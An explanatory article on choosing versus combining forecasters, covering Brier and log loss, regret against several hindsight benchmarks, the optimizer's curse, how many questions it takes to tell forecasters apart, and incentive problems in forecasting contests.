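# Picking the best forecaster in hindsight versus combining forecasters automatically: regret and the choice of a method without knowing the future

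## Choosing a forecaster before the outcome is known

Forecast selection and forecast combination are two ways of getting a single forecast when people, statistical methods or computer models have made different predictions of the same thing. A shop may have three different estimates of next week's sales and one order to place. Clemen and Winkler (1986) considered gross national product, for which four major econometric models can give different forecasts while the decision maker wants one number.

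A decision that relies on a forecast has to be made before anyone can know which forecaster will be closest. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied how to choose which forecast to trust, or how to combine them all by a rule that doesn't require knowing the future. One way to judge such a rule is by its regret, which is its extra loss compared with a benchmark chosen after the outcomes are known.

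### Forecasters, pools and track records

A forecaster is any source of forecasts, such as a person, a statistical method, an AI system or a market. Computer scientists call a forecaster an "expert", even when it is a formula that always gives 0.3. The pool is the set of forecasters available to choose from or combine.

Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, used eight bookmakers as a pool of forecasters for 6,473 English football matches. Bookmakers quote odds, so Vovk and Zhdanov had to convert them to probabilities. Suppose a bookmaker pays 2.00 for each unit staked on a home win, 3.40 on a draw and 4.00 on an away win. The reciprocals of these odds are 0.500, 0.294 and 0.250, which add up to 1.044. The surplus over 1 is the bookmaker's margin. Dividing each reciprocal by 1.044 removes it and leaves probabilities of about 0.48, 0.28 and 0.24.

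Loss measures how bad a forecast was once the outcome is known, and lower is better. A forecaster's track record is its losses on the questions already resolved. Selecting by track record means using the forecasts of only one member of the pool, normally the one with the lowest loss so far. An ensemble is a single forecast made by combining several, using a rule fixed in advance.

A backtest is a trial of one of these methods on past data, using at each point only the information available then. It is easy to break this condition by accident. For example, someone might find that model X had the lowest loss over five years of sales and report that loss as a backtest result. This is not a backtest, because nobody could have known in the first year to pick X.

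### Three losses

Squared error suits forecasts of quantities. If the forecast is f and the outcome is y, the loss is (f − y)². If a shop makes 200 sales, a forecast of 210 has a loss of 100 and a forecast of 220 has a loss of 400. One miss of 20 therefore adds twice as much loss as two misses of 10.

For a yes/no question, the forecast is a probability p, and the outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared error (p − o)², usually averaged over many questions. A forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 either way.

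The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted to stop weather forecasters from "playing the system" by announcing something other than what they believed in order to score better. His formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the figure that most people now call the Brier score. Anyone comparing published scores has to check which version each one uses.

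One of Brier's examples shows how the score discourages gaming. It rained on 3 days out of 10. A forecaster who cannot tell one day from another does best by announcing 0.3 every day, which loses 0.21 a day on the modern scale (0.42 on Brier's original scale). Announcing 0 every day loses 0.30. If the score used the plain distance between p and o instead of its square, announcing 0.3 would lose 0.42 a day and announcing 0 would still lose 0.30, so a forecaster who cared about the score would announce 0 every day instead of the honest 0.3. Statisticians call a loss "proper" if honest probabilities earn the best score on average. The Brier score is proper, unlike the plain distance. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* makes the same point in explaining why the square matters.

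Log loss is also proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened: −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. A forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 if the event happens and 2.30 if it does not. The Brier score on a question is at most 1, but log loss has no upper limit. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, and a forecast of exactly 0 has an infinite loss, which leaves the forecaster's total infinite however good its later forecasts are. A pool with one reckless member can therefore look quite different under the two losses.

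### Four questions, three forecasters

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose forecasters A, B and C each give probabilities for four yes/no questions. Only the events in questions 1 and 3 happen. Each cell of the table gives the forecast, with its squared error in brackets.

| Question | Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 (0.01) | 0.5 (0.25) | 0.7 (0.09) |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 (0.36) | 0.1 (0.01) | 0.7 (0.49) |
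| 3 | 1 | 0.8 (0.04) | 0.6 (0.16) | 0.3 (0.49) |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 (0.25) | 0.2 (0.04) | 0.4 (0.16) |
| **Total loss** | | **0.66** | **0.46** | **1.23** |

B has the lowest total. Answering 0.5 to every question would have given a total of 1.00, which is better than C's. Yet C was closer than A on question 4. Log loss puts the three in the same order, with totals of 1.53 for B, 1.94 for A and 3.28 for C.

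B's win is visible only in the bottom row. A led by a wide margin after question 1, but B led after question 2, with a running total of 0.26 against A's 0.37. A led again after question 3, 0.41 to 0.42, and B after question 4. A record longer than four questions does not always settle which forecaster is best. Over the thousands of football matches that Vovk and Zhdanov collected, the bookmaker with the lowest total loss kept changing.

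### What a person can do without knowing the future

Put yourself just before question 4. Three questions have resolved, and A has given 0.5, B 0.2 and C 0.4.

You can select the forecaster with the best record. A leads by a hundredth of a point, so selection gives 0.5. This method is simple to carry out, easy to defend to a boss, and makes full use of a forecaster who really is better than the others. But the record could overstate the forecaster's skill. Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer (2018), in *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package*, warn that a model chosen this way may be accurate on the sample used to choose it but unreliable on new data.

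You can average all the forecasts with equal weights. For 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, the average is about 0.37. This needs no track record, so it works on the first day, and there are no weights to estimate badly. But it gives C, whose record is terrible, as much weight as B. Weak forecasters can make the average less accurate, which is why Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of work, treat the forecasters' accuracy and diversity as the two things that decide how well simple averages do.

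You can also learn weights from the forecasters' record. Someone who had seen the first three questions might put 0.45 on A, 0.45 on B and 0.10 on C, which gives a forecast of 0.355. A trained ensemble uses weights estimated from a stretch of past data, while online weighting updates the weights after every resolved question. Either way, the weights are only as reliable as the record they are based on, and three questions give very little evidence of how much better B is than C.

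All of these methods assign weights to the forecasters, but they differ in how much they rely on the past. Selection gives one forecaster a weight of 1 and the others 0, averaging gives each a third, and learned weights can fall anywhere in between.

A computer can carry out any of the three automatically, which is useful to a firm with thousands of products that cannot have an analyst choose a method for each. Meisenbacher, Turowski and colleagues (2022), in *Review of Automated Time Series Forecasting Pipelines*, divide forecasting into five stages: cleaning the data, constructing useful inputs, tuning the settings of the methods, selecting a method, and ensembling. Because selection and ensembling are separate stages, a system can do both, for instance by picking a few good methods and averaging them. Most of the papers they reviewed automated only two or three of the five stages.

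### Two research traditions

Work on these choices grew up in two places that for a long time had little to do with each other.

Statisticians and economists came to this problem through forecast combination. In 1818 Laplace worked out how to combine two estimates of the same quantity, but concluded that the method could not be used without knowing how the errors were distributed (Clemen, 1989, *Combining forecasts*). In 1906 Francis Galton went to a competition for guessing the weight of an ox and found that the average of 787 guesses was very close to the true weight.

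The modern literature began in 1963, when the statistician Barnard compared two methods of forecasting airline traffic, the then-new Box–Jenkins procedure and an older one based on smoothing past values. Clements (2017) gives the series as world airline passenger miles per month. Box–Jenkins was more accurate, but a simple average of the two beat both. Granger (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, later remarked that the natural thing would have been to keep the winner and discard the loser. The average's success prompted the question of whether unequal weights would do better still.

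In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts, using each one's past errors to set its weight. They argued against selecting a single forecast because the discarded one "nearly always contains some useful independent information", either because it draws on variables that the other leaves out or because it assumes a different relationship between the same variables. In the second case, they cautioned, combining does not necessarily improve on the better forecast, though it sometimes can. Crane and Crotty had already proposed combining forecasts by regression in 1967, and Zarnowitz noted in the same year that an average of several forecasts of national output was superior. But the theory began with the work of Bates and Granger and of D. J. Reid. Twenty years later, Clemen listed more than 200 publications on combining forecasts,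 and Wang and colleagues counted nearly 14% of all forecasting papers published by 2021 as dealing with combination.

Computer scientists came to the problem by a different route in the late 1980s and called it prediction with expert advice. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, a revision of work first published in 1989, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) considered a learner who has reason to believe that some method in a pool will do well but does not know which. In *Aggregating strategies*, Vovk (1990) extended the problem to decisions in general and built a combined strategy whose total loss is not much bigger than that of any strategy in the pool, whatever happens.

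"Whatever happens" is meant literally. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, set the scene with daily weather. Each morning you hear several experts' probabilities of rain, then announce your own. During the day it rains or it does not, and in the evening everyone gets a score. You may assume nothing about the weather. It need not follow any pattern, and an opponent might even be choosing it to embarrass you. Under those conditions no method can promise to do better than guessing at random, so a promise about your total loss on its own would be worthless. What a method can promise is that you will finish not much worse than the best expert in the pool. (Their loss is the plain distance between p and o, which is not proper. They chose it because it has a different meaning: if you turned your probability into a yes or no by tossing a suitably biased coin,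 it would be your chance of being wrong.)

Bates and Granger weighted forecasters by their past errors, which helps only if future errors resemble past ones. Under that assumption, an analyst can aim to beat the best single forecaster, which the airline forecasts had already shown to be possible. The expert-advice researchers dropped the assumption and, in the basic version of their problem, aimed only to do nearly as well as the best forecaster.

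Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, trace their version to work by the mathematicians James Hannan and Thomas Cover in the 1950s and 1960s. They also settle a recent conjecture about the imaginary opponent by proving that, with six or more experts, no single fixed way of advancing experts according to their current rank is always the opponent's most damaging strategy. Nobody yet knows the opponent's best strategy in pools of that size.

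## What counts as the best in hindsight, and how regret is measured

A promise to do not much worse than the best forecaster in the pool depends on what "not much worse" and "best" mean. Regret measures how much worse a rule does than that forecaster. "Best" can reasonably be defined in several ways, and a rule can look good under one definition and bad under another.

### The definition of regret

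Suppose that T questions have resolved. For question t, let fₜ be the forecast that a rule gave, yₜ the outcome and ℓ the loss. Then

regret = Σₜ ℓ(fₜ, yₜ) − H

where the sum runs over all T questions and H is the total loss of a stated hindsight benchmark. A regret of zero means that the rule did exactly as well as the benchmark, and a negative regret means that it did better. Dividing by T gives the regret per question, which makes records of different lengths comparable.

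A selector could choose by track record on the four questions that A, B and C answered. Nobody has a record before question 1, so the selector could start with the average of the three forecasts, 0.7, and lose 0.09. After that it uses the forecaster with the best record so far, which is A, then B, then A again, and loses 0.36, 0.16 and 0.25, for a total of 0.86. B's total was 0.46, so the regret against B is 0.40, or 0.10 per question. On each of the last three questions, whichever of A and B had the better record did worse than the other.

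"Regret" can also mean how much worse off someone is for acting on a wrong forecast, which is usually called decision regret. Suppose a shop buys an item for 2, sells it for 5 and throws away any leftovers. Customers want 200. A shop that forecast 210 and ordered that many makes a profit of 580, and one that forecast and ordered 190 makes 570. Ordering 200 would have made 600, so the decision regrets are 20 and 30, although both forecasts have a squared error of 100. If the supplier sells only in boxes of 50, both shops order 200 and neither has any decision regret. Decision regret compares an action with the best possible action and depends on prices. Research on combining forecasts normally uses "regret" to mean forecast regret, which compares a rule with the forecasters in a pool and depends only on the loss.

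### Four benchmarks, from lenient to strict

The most common benchmark is the best single forecaster in hindsight, meaning the one with the smallest total loss over the whole period. Here that is B, with a total loss of 0.46.

The best fixed mix in hindsight is the set of weights, the same on every question, that would have given the lowest total loss. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. In the example, C gets no weight, because moving any weight to C raises the total. With weight w on A and 1 − w on B, the error on question 1 is −0.1w − 0.5(1 − w). Squaring this and doing the same for the other three questions gives a total loss of 0.54w² − 0.34w + 0.46. Setting w to 1 gives A's total of 0.66, and setting it to 0 gives B's 0.46. The total is lowest, at about 0.406, when w = 0.34/1.08, or about 0.315.

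The best choice per question in hindsight takes the forecaster with the smallest loss on each question and adds up those losses. That is A on questions 1 and 3 and B on questions 2 and 4, for a total of 0.10. To find the best single forecaster, one instead adds up each forecaster's losses first and then picks the smallest total.

A benchmark between these two may switch forecaster a limited number of times. It suits cases where the best forecaster changes, for example when a model built for normal years stops working in a recession. With no switch allowed, the best sequence is B throughout. With one switch, it is A on question 1 and B from then on, for a total loss of 0.22. A second switch does not help, and a third lowers the loss to 0.10, the total from picking the best forecaster on each question. Allowing more switches can make the benchmark stricter because there are more sequences to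 choose from in hindsight. For three forecasters and four questions, there are 3 sequences without a switch, 21 with at most one and 81 with no limit.

The table gives the regret of three rules against each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Choice made in hindsight | Total loss | Regret of selection (0.860) | Regret of the average of A, B and C (0.630) | Regret of the average of A and B (0.425) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
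| Best single forecaster | B | 0.460 | 0.400 | 0.170 | −0.035 |
| Best fixed mix | 0.315 on A, 0.685 on B | 0.406 | 0.454 | 0.224 | 0.019 |
| At most one switch | A, then B from question 2 | 0.220 | 0.640 | 0.410 | 0.205 |
| Best choice per question | A, B, A, B | 0.100 | 0.760 | 0.530 | 0.325 |

Part of this order holds for any data. The best fixed mix never has a higher total loss than the best single forecaster, because putting all the weight on one forecaster is itself a fixed mix. Allowing more switches between forecasters never raises the lowest possible total loss either. On yes/no questions, no mix can beat choosing the best forecaster for each question. The outcome is 0 or 1, so all the forecasts lie on the same side of it, and no average of them can be closer to it than the closest one.

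That last point doesn't hold for forecasts of quantities. If two people forecast highs of 18 and 22 degrees and the actual high is 20, their average is exactly right, though each of them is off by 2 degrees. An average can therefore beat even picking the best forecaster for each question.

### Averages and negative regret

In the example, the average of all three forecasters has a loss of 0.630, so its regret against B is 0.17. The average of A and B alone has a loss of 0.425, lower than that of B, the better of the two, because A and B made their large errors on different questions and squared error penalizes large errors heavily.

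But leaving out C was itself a hindsight choice. After question 1, B had the worst record, so someone who dropped the worst forecaster then would have been left with A and C. The other two pairs do badly, as the average of A and C loses 0.868 and the average of B and C loses 0.713. Anyone who searches a pool for a good subset, averages it and then reports a negative regret is comparing one hindsight choice with another. The regret of −0.035 would be meaningful only if there had been a reason to exclude C before question 1, such as C's record on earlier questions.

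### The luck in a hindsight winner

B had the lowest loss in the sample. That does not make B the forecaster with the lowest expected loss, meaning the average loss over all the ways in which the questions could have turned out. Nobody can observe the expected loss directly. The observed winner's total tends to flatter the winner, and the proof takes one line. Let L₁, …, L_N be the totals of the N forecasters. Whatever happens, the smallest total is no larger than Lⱼ for any forecaster j, so its expected value is no larger than the expected value of Lⱼ. This is true for every j, including the best, and so

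E[minᵢ Lᵢ] ≤ minⱼ E[Lⱼ].

The size of the gap depends on whether the minimum is taken over the forecasters' expected total losses, their actual total losses, or their losses in each round. Suppose two people call the winners of 100 tennis matches, each by tossing their own coin, and every wrong call adds a loss of 1. Each expects to be wrong 50 times, but the one who does better will be wrong about 47 times on average. Picking the better call for each match in hindsight loses only 25 on average, because both coins are wrong in a quarter of the matches.

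Over 10,000 matches, the expected loss of each forecaster is 5,000, the loss of the best single forecaster is about 4,972, and the loss of the best choice per match is 2,500. Luck now lowers the best single forecaster's total by about 0.6% of the expected loss, down from about 6%, because good and bad luck have had time to cancel. It still lowers the total for the best choice per match by 50%, because picking again on every match prevents the luck from cancelling. A larger pool increases the effect of luck. With ten coin tossers, the best choice per match would be wrong about once in a thousand matches, although none of the ten knows anything about tennis.

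*Think Before You Forecast* (Liang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses two small examples to show that a hindsight pick can mislead in both directions. A pool contains only the forecasts −1 and 1, and the loss is squared error.

- If the outcome is 0, picking the closer forecast in hindsight loses 1 whichever one you pick. The average of the two is 0 and loses nothing.
- If the outcome is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the hindsight pick is right every time and loses nothing. Without knowing the future, the best possible mix is 0, which always loses 1.

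In the first case, the per-question benchmark is too lenient, because a plain average beats it. In the second, it can't be reached, because the information available beforehand doesn't show which forecast will be right. Liang and colleagues therefore treat the gap between a usable rule and the hindsight pick as a sign that the pool contains good forecasts, not as an improvement that someone could obtain.

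### How far apart the benchmarks are on real data

The differences are large in practice. In *A Verifier from the Past*, Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) worked with time series foundation models, which are AI models trained once on a large collection of series and then used on new series without further training. They gave the same model up to about fifty altered versions of a series' history, such as only its most recent half, or the changes between successive values rather than the values. The model makes a somewhat different forecast from each version, so the versions act as a pool of forecasters.

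Choudhry and colleagues' usable rule backtests all the versions on past data, keeps up to three that beat the unaltered history, and averages these with the ordinary forecast. The choice is the same for a whole dataset. To see how much better it could have been, they compared the rule with choices that use the outcomes, on 53 datasets (strictly, combinations of a dataset, a frequency and a forecast length) that were long enough to split in two. The loss was the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the accuracy of a forecast that gives a whole range of possible values instead of one number. Each figure in the table is the percentage reduction in loss compared with the model's ordinary forecast.

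| Model | Usable rule | Best version per dataset, chosen on other forecast windows | Best version per dataset, chosen and scored on the same windows | Best version per forecast window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.32 | 4.10 | 5.36 | 19.4 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.50 | 1.48 | 3.43 | 16.6 |
| PatchTST-FM-R1 | 0.41 | 1.42 | 3.54 | 17.5 |
| Toto-2-313M | 0.61 | 1.37 | 2.95 | 16.6 |

A forecast window is one stretch of the future the model has to forecast. The usable rule captures almost none of the available gain when measured against the last column, but between about 30% and 45% when measured against the best version for each dataset, chosen using other windows.

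The two middle columns show that a hindsight winner owes some of its apparent gain to luck. A version chosen and scored on the same windows looks 1.3 to 2.5 times as good as it does on windows not used to choose it. For three of the four models, more than half of the apparent gain disappears. Part of the drop could also come from a real change in which version works best, because the two halves of each dataset are consecutive stretches of time.

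The last column cannot be all luck, because backtests contain some information about single windows. For Chronos-2, the rank correlation between the versions' backtest order and their actual order was typically 0.63 for whole datasets but only 0.25 for single windows, which is a weak guide. The version ranked first in the backtest was actually the best on about 19% of datasets and 11% of windows, while a random pick would be right only 1% or 2% of the time. Choudhry and colleagues call the per-window figures a diagnostic and not a target, and add that an average could in principle do even better.

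Liang and colleagues found a similar gap with a pool of 80 forecasts, also made by varying the inputs and outputs of one model. They tested 432 combinations of six models, six datasets, four forecast lengths and three random seeds. Picking the closest of the 80 forecasts once each outcome was known cut the squared error by 26%. Their best usable rule, an ensemble built up step by step on earlier data, cut it by 8%. Using the single candidate with the best record on validation data cut it by less than 3%.

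They also trained a classifier to imitate the strictest benchmark by predicting the winning candidate on each occasion, but this raised the squared error by 23%. The benchmark's own result kept improving as Liang and colleagues increased the pool from 1 forecast to 80. It could not have got worse, because adding even a poor forecast to a pool never makes the closest one less accurate.

The per-question benchmark might be more informative when the forecasters are separate models, each with its own strengths. In *SYNAPSE*, Das, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested six time series foundation models on 23 datasets. They built an "oracle" that used, at every time step, the model whose forecast turned out best. It beat all six models by a wide margin. In many fields it switched models at about half of the time steps, though the rate ranged from 14% for economic and financial series to 58% for short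 forecasts of transport.

The oracle's frequent switching is, on its own, weak evidence that a good system has to change its weights from step to step, though Das and colleagues take it that way. If six equally good models made unrelated errors, the oracle would switch at five steps out of six, and nobody could predict any of the switches. A more useful figure is how often a rule that cannot see the outcome agrees with the oracle. Synapse, their own system, weights each model by its recent accuracy, and its top-ranked model was the oracle's choice at 23.5% of steps, compared with about 17% for random guessing among six.

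Synapse nevertheless did well against a more lenient benchmark, the best single model in hindsight. On the same kind of score that Choudhry and colleagues used, its loss was 0.496, compared with 0.516 for the best single model and 0.517 for the median of the six forecasts. Its regret against the best single model was therefore negative. A version that combined the six models with equal weights scored 0.507, so nearly half of the improvement over the best single model did not depend on changing the weights. For short forecasts, Synapse and the best single model tied at 0.517.

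*When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (Crosse, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether anyone can learn to predict which model will do best on each question. It used five models that predict whether a student will drop out of an introductory computer science course, based on the student's clicks on the edX learning platform. The study tested 16 versions of the task, which differed in how many days of clicks the models used and how far ahead they predicted. Choosing the best model for each student in hindsight was on average 9.7 percentage points more accurate than using the best single model, with a range of 4.5 to 15.5 points.

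Crosse and colleagues then trained selectors to choose a model for each student without seeing the outcome. One type imitated the hindsight choices, and others used reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for choices that turn out well. In the main version of the task, the best single model was right for 76.2% of students and the hindsight choice for 82.5%. The selectors were right for between 74.3% and 75.3%, so they did worse than the best single model.

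This seems to be because the best model often differed between similar students. On average, only 39% of a student's ten nearest neighbours in the data shared the same best model. For 78% of students, at least two of the five models were right, and the "best" was the one that had given the true outcome a slightly higher probability. Giving the selectors more detailed inputs or ten times as much training data did not close the gap. These results come from one course and one set of models, so a different kind of information about the students might still help. But the 9.7 points did not show that there was a pattern a selector could learn.

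Crosse and colleagues also report what they call regret, the share of students for whom a selector chose a wrong model when another model was right. This measures each choice against the best choice for that question. Regret was about 6% for the best single model and between 9% and 10% for the trained selectors.

### Which benchmark makes a fair target

The best single forecaster in hindsight is the fairest target for most purposes, because someone could have chosen that forecaster at the start, by knowledge or by luck. Luck plays only a small part once there are many questions relative to the number of forecasters. Expert-advice researchers also use this benchmark in their guarantee.

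The best forecaster in hindsight is harder to match than it sounds, because a person who selects a forecaster in advance usually gets a worse one. In a larger test by Crosse and colleagues with 2,000 students, the best single model in hindsight was right for 75.3% of them, while the model that did best on the training data was right for only 74.4%. Their best selector also reached 75.3%, so it had no regret against the best model in hindsight and beat the model a careful person would have chosen.

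The best fixed mix is also a fair target when the record is long and the pool is small. With dozens of forecasters and a short record, the hindsight weights can fit chance patterns in the sample, so they need to be chosen on some of the questions and scored on the others, as Choudhry and colleagues did. A benchmark that allows a few switches is reasonable if there is reason to think that the best forecaster changes. As the number of permitted switches approaches the number of questions, this benchmark becomes the same as picking the best forecaster separately for each question.

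The score from choosing the best forecaster on each question mostly measures luck and the size of the pool, as the coin tossers show. It still helps in deciding whether to build a selector. If it is hardly better than the score of the best single forecaster, no method of picking one forecaster at a time can gain much, and the effort is better spent on combining forecasters or finding new ones. A wide gap does not support building a selector, since ten coin tossers would also produce one.

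## Why past winners often disappoint

The obvious way to try to match the best single forecaster in hindsight is to use the one with the best track record so far. That forecaster should do well again if past losses show who is skilled, skill lasts, and the next questions resemble those already resolved. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the other two hold.

### The optimizer's curse

The forecaster with the best record in a pool has usually had some luck, like the coin tossers who called tennis matches. In 2006 two decision analysts, James Smith and Robert Winkler, named this effect the optimizer's curse. It affects anyone who chooses among options by their estimated value, such as a company comparing ways to develop an oil field. Even if each estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate.

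Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that carries over to forecasters. Let Rᵢ be forecaster i's record, measured as mean loss per question, and let μᵢ be the same forecaster's expected loss per question. Call the forecaster with the lowest record w and the one with the lowest expected loss b. Then R_w ≤ R_b and μ_w ≥ μ_b, so

R_w − μ_w ≤ R_b − μ_b.

The choice of b does not depend on how the questions turn out, so R_b equals μ_b on average. The right-hand side therefore averages zero, and the left-hand side averages zero or less. This means the winner's recorded loss tends to be lower than both the winner's own expected loss and that of the best forecaster in the pool.

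Smith and Winkler calculated the size of this effect when all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed. On average, the best of two estimates is too good by 0.56 standard errors, the best of five by 1.16 and the best of ten by 1.54. Suppose ten forecasters each have an expected loss of 0.20 per question, and each has a record of 36 questions. If the loss on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15, each forecaster's average loss has a standard error of 0.025. The best of the ten records will then show a loss of about 0.20 − 1.54 × 0.025 = 0.162 on average, but the forecaster who earned it still has an expected loss of 0.20 on future questions.

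Real forecasters differ in skill, so the table also includes two pools of ten forecasters whose expected losses vary around 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02. All the figures are averages over many such pools.

| | Equal skill, 36 questions | Skill varies, 36 questions | Skill varies, 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's record | 0.162 | 0.151 | 0.167 |
| Winner's expected loss | 0.200 | 0.181 | 0.171 |
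| Expected loss of the best forecaster | 0.200 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| Disappointment (winner's expected loss minus record) | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.004 |
| Cost of not picking the best forecaster | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.002 |

The last two rows measure different things. When all the forecasters are equally skilled, the disappointment is greatest, but picking the winner does no harm because nobody in the pool was better. Gelman (2026) likewise argues in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse lies in an over-optimistic estimate and does not imply a bad decision. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) link the two quantities in *Valuing Winners*, a study of experiments that compare several versions of a product or policy. The disappointment equals the amount by which the best option's true value exceeds the winner's, plus the amount by which the winner's record beats the best option's true value. In the middle column,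 0.030 = 0.012 + 0.018. They call the first amount "regret", though it compares expected losses, not the losses on questions that have resolved.

The calculation treats the records as independent, but forecasters in a pool usually answer the same questions. A run of hard questions worsens all their records together, which doesn't change who comes first. Smith and Winkler note that the disappointment is smaller when errors move together.

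A winner's past score can be much higher than its later accuracy. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a system wrote four new versions of its instructions, scored them on a small set of test items and kept the best one if it beat the current version. With 16 test items, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on 600 other items. With 256 test items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

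### How many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

The best way to compare two forecasters is to take the difference between their losses on each question and average the differences. Because both forecasters answer the same question, its difficulty largely cancels out. If the differences have a standard deviation of σ, their average over n questions has a standard error of σ/√n.

Suppose the true gap between the forecasters is g. An analyst wants a test that wrongly finds a difference only 5% of the time when there is none, and that detects a gap of size g 80% of the time. The gap then has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors wide, which gives

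n = (2.80 σ / g)².

With σ = 0.15 and a gap of g = 0.01, n is 42², or about 1,760 questions. A firm that makes one forecast a month would need 147 years to make that many. Halving the gap quadruples the number, so a gap of 0.02 takes about 440 questions and a gap of 0.005 takes about 7,060.

A gap of 0.01 in squared error is large enough to matter. If an event has a 50% chance of happening, it is the difference between a forecaster who says 0.5 and one who says 0.4 or 0.6. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities*, calculates that someone whose probabilities are always off by 0.1 in this way has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay also shows that the standard deviation of the gap between two forecasters' average losses over n questions is at most δ/√n, where δ is the typical difference between their probabilities. A figure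 like σ = 0.15 therefore suits two people whose forecasts usually differ by about 15 percentage points.

MacKay applied the same reasoning to a contest he had won, in which members of the mathematics department at York gave probabilities for the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. His average loss was 0.298, while giving each result a one-third chance would have lost 0.333. He beat the runner-up, who had copied bookmakers' odds, by 0.002. As a rule of thumb, a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the lead is more than 0.02, so MacKay concluded that he had probably been lucky.

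Picking a good forecaster from a larger pool takes more questions, but the number grows slowly with the size of the pool. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) proves that if n forecasters report honestly, then after 2 ln(n/δ)/ε² independent questions, the one with the best record has an expected loss within ε of the lowest with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 0.05, going from 10 forecasters to 1,000 less than doubles the number of questions.

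### The prediction tournament paradox

The winner of a large forecasting contest can be a mediocre forecaster, even when the better of any two contestants usually beats the other. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests in which 300 contestants forecast 100 yes/no questions with true probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95. Each contestant had an error size, spread evenly from 0 to 0.3 across the field, and gave the true probability plus or minus that error at random. A contestant whose error was 0.05 smaller than a rival's beat that rival about 75% of the time, and a difference of 0.10 raised this to about 90%. Yet the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate of the 300, and the most accurate contestants never won.

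The best contestants all give nearly the same forecasts, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants' forecasts vary more, and some will happen to err towards the actual outcomes. Suppose all 100 events have a true probability of 0.5. A perfect forecaster says 0.5 each time and loses exactly 25. Someone who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random loses 26 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.98, and someone who says 0.3 or 0.7 at random loses 29, with a standard deviation of 1.83. In a field of 300, a few will do about three standard deviations better than their average, so the winning total is about 23, which the perfect forecaster cannot reach.

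The result depends on the top of the field being nearly perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's error to a range of 0.15 to 0.45, the chance of winning fell steadily with rank, though winners were still less concentrated among the best forecasters than he had expected. He also points out that contestants' errors are independent in the model. Real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their forecasts would cover fewer of the possible lucky patterns. It is therefore unclear how often the paradox occurs in real contests, but a contest of 100 questions is too short to assume that the winner was one of the best forecasters.

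### Contests that reward extreme forecasts

So far we have assumed that forecasters report what they believe. A proper loss such as the Brier score rewards this if each forecaster wants the best expected score, but not if only the top score wins a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two people forecasting an event, one who believes its probability is 0.8 and another who believes it is 0.9. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.95 instead, she expects a worse score, but she thinks her chance of winning rises to 80%, because she now wins whenever the event happens.

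Frongillo and colleagues describe an example in which an honest forecaster cannot win. An event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice forecasts 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it does not, although Alice is the best forecaster.

People do act on these incentives. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games on the data science site Kaggle. He told the site that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. A leader has the opposite incentive. MacKay made his last few World Cup forecasts more cautious than he believed was right, to protect his lead.

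One remedy is to pick the winner partly by chance. In a mechanism by Witkowski and colleagues, each question awards one point by lottery, and whoever has the most points at the end wins the prize. With n forecasters, each one's chance of getting the point is 1/n plus 1/n times the difference between their score and the average score of the others. A higher expected score always means a higher chance of a point, so forecasters do best by reporting honestly. But the lottery adds noise. With 300 contestants, even a forecaster with a perfect score would have only a 1 in 150 chance of winning each point if the other 299 all got the lowest possible score. Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of questions this method needs to pick a good forecaster grows slightly faster than the number of contestants. They also propose a method from online learning that needs far fewer questions but makes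 honesty only approximately the best policy.

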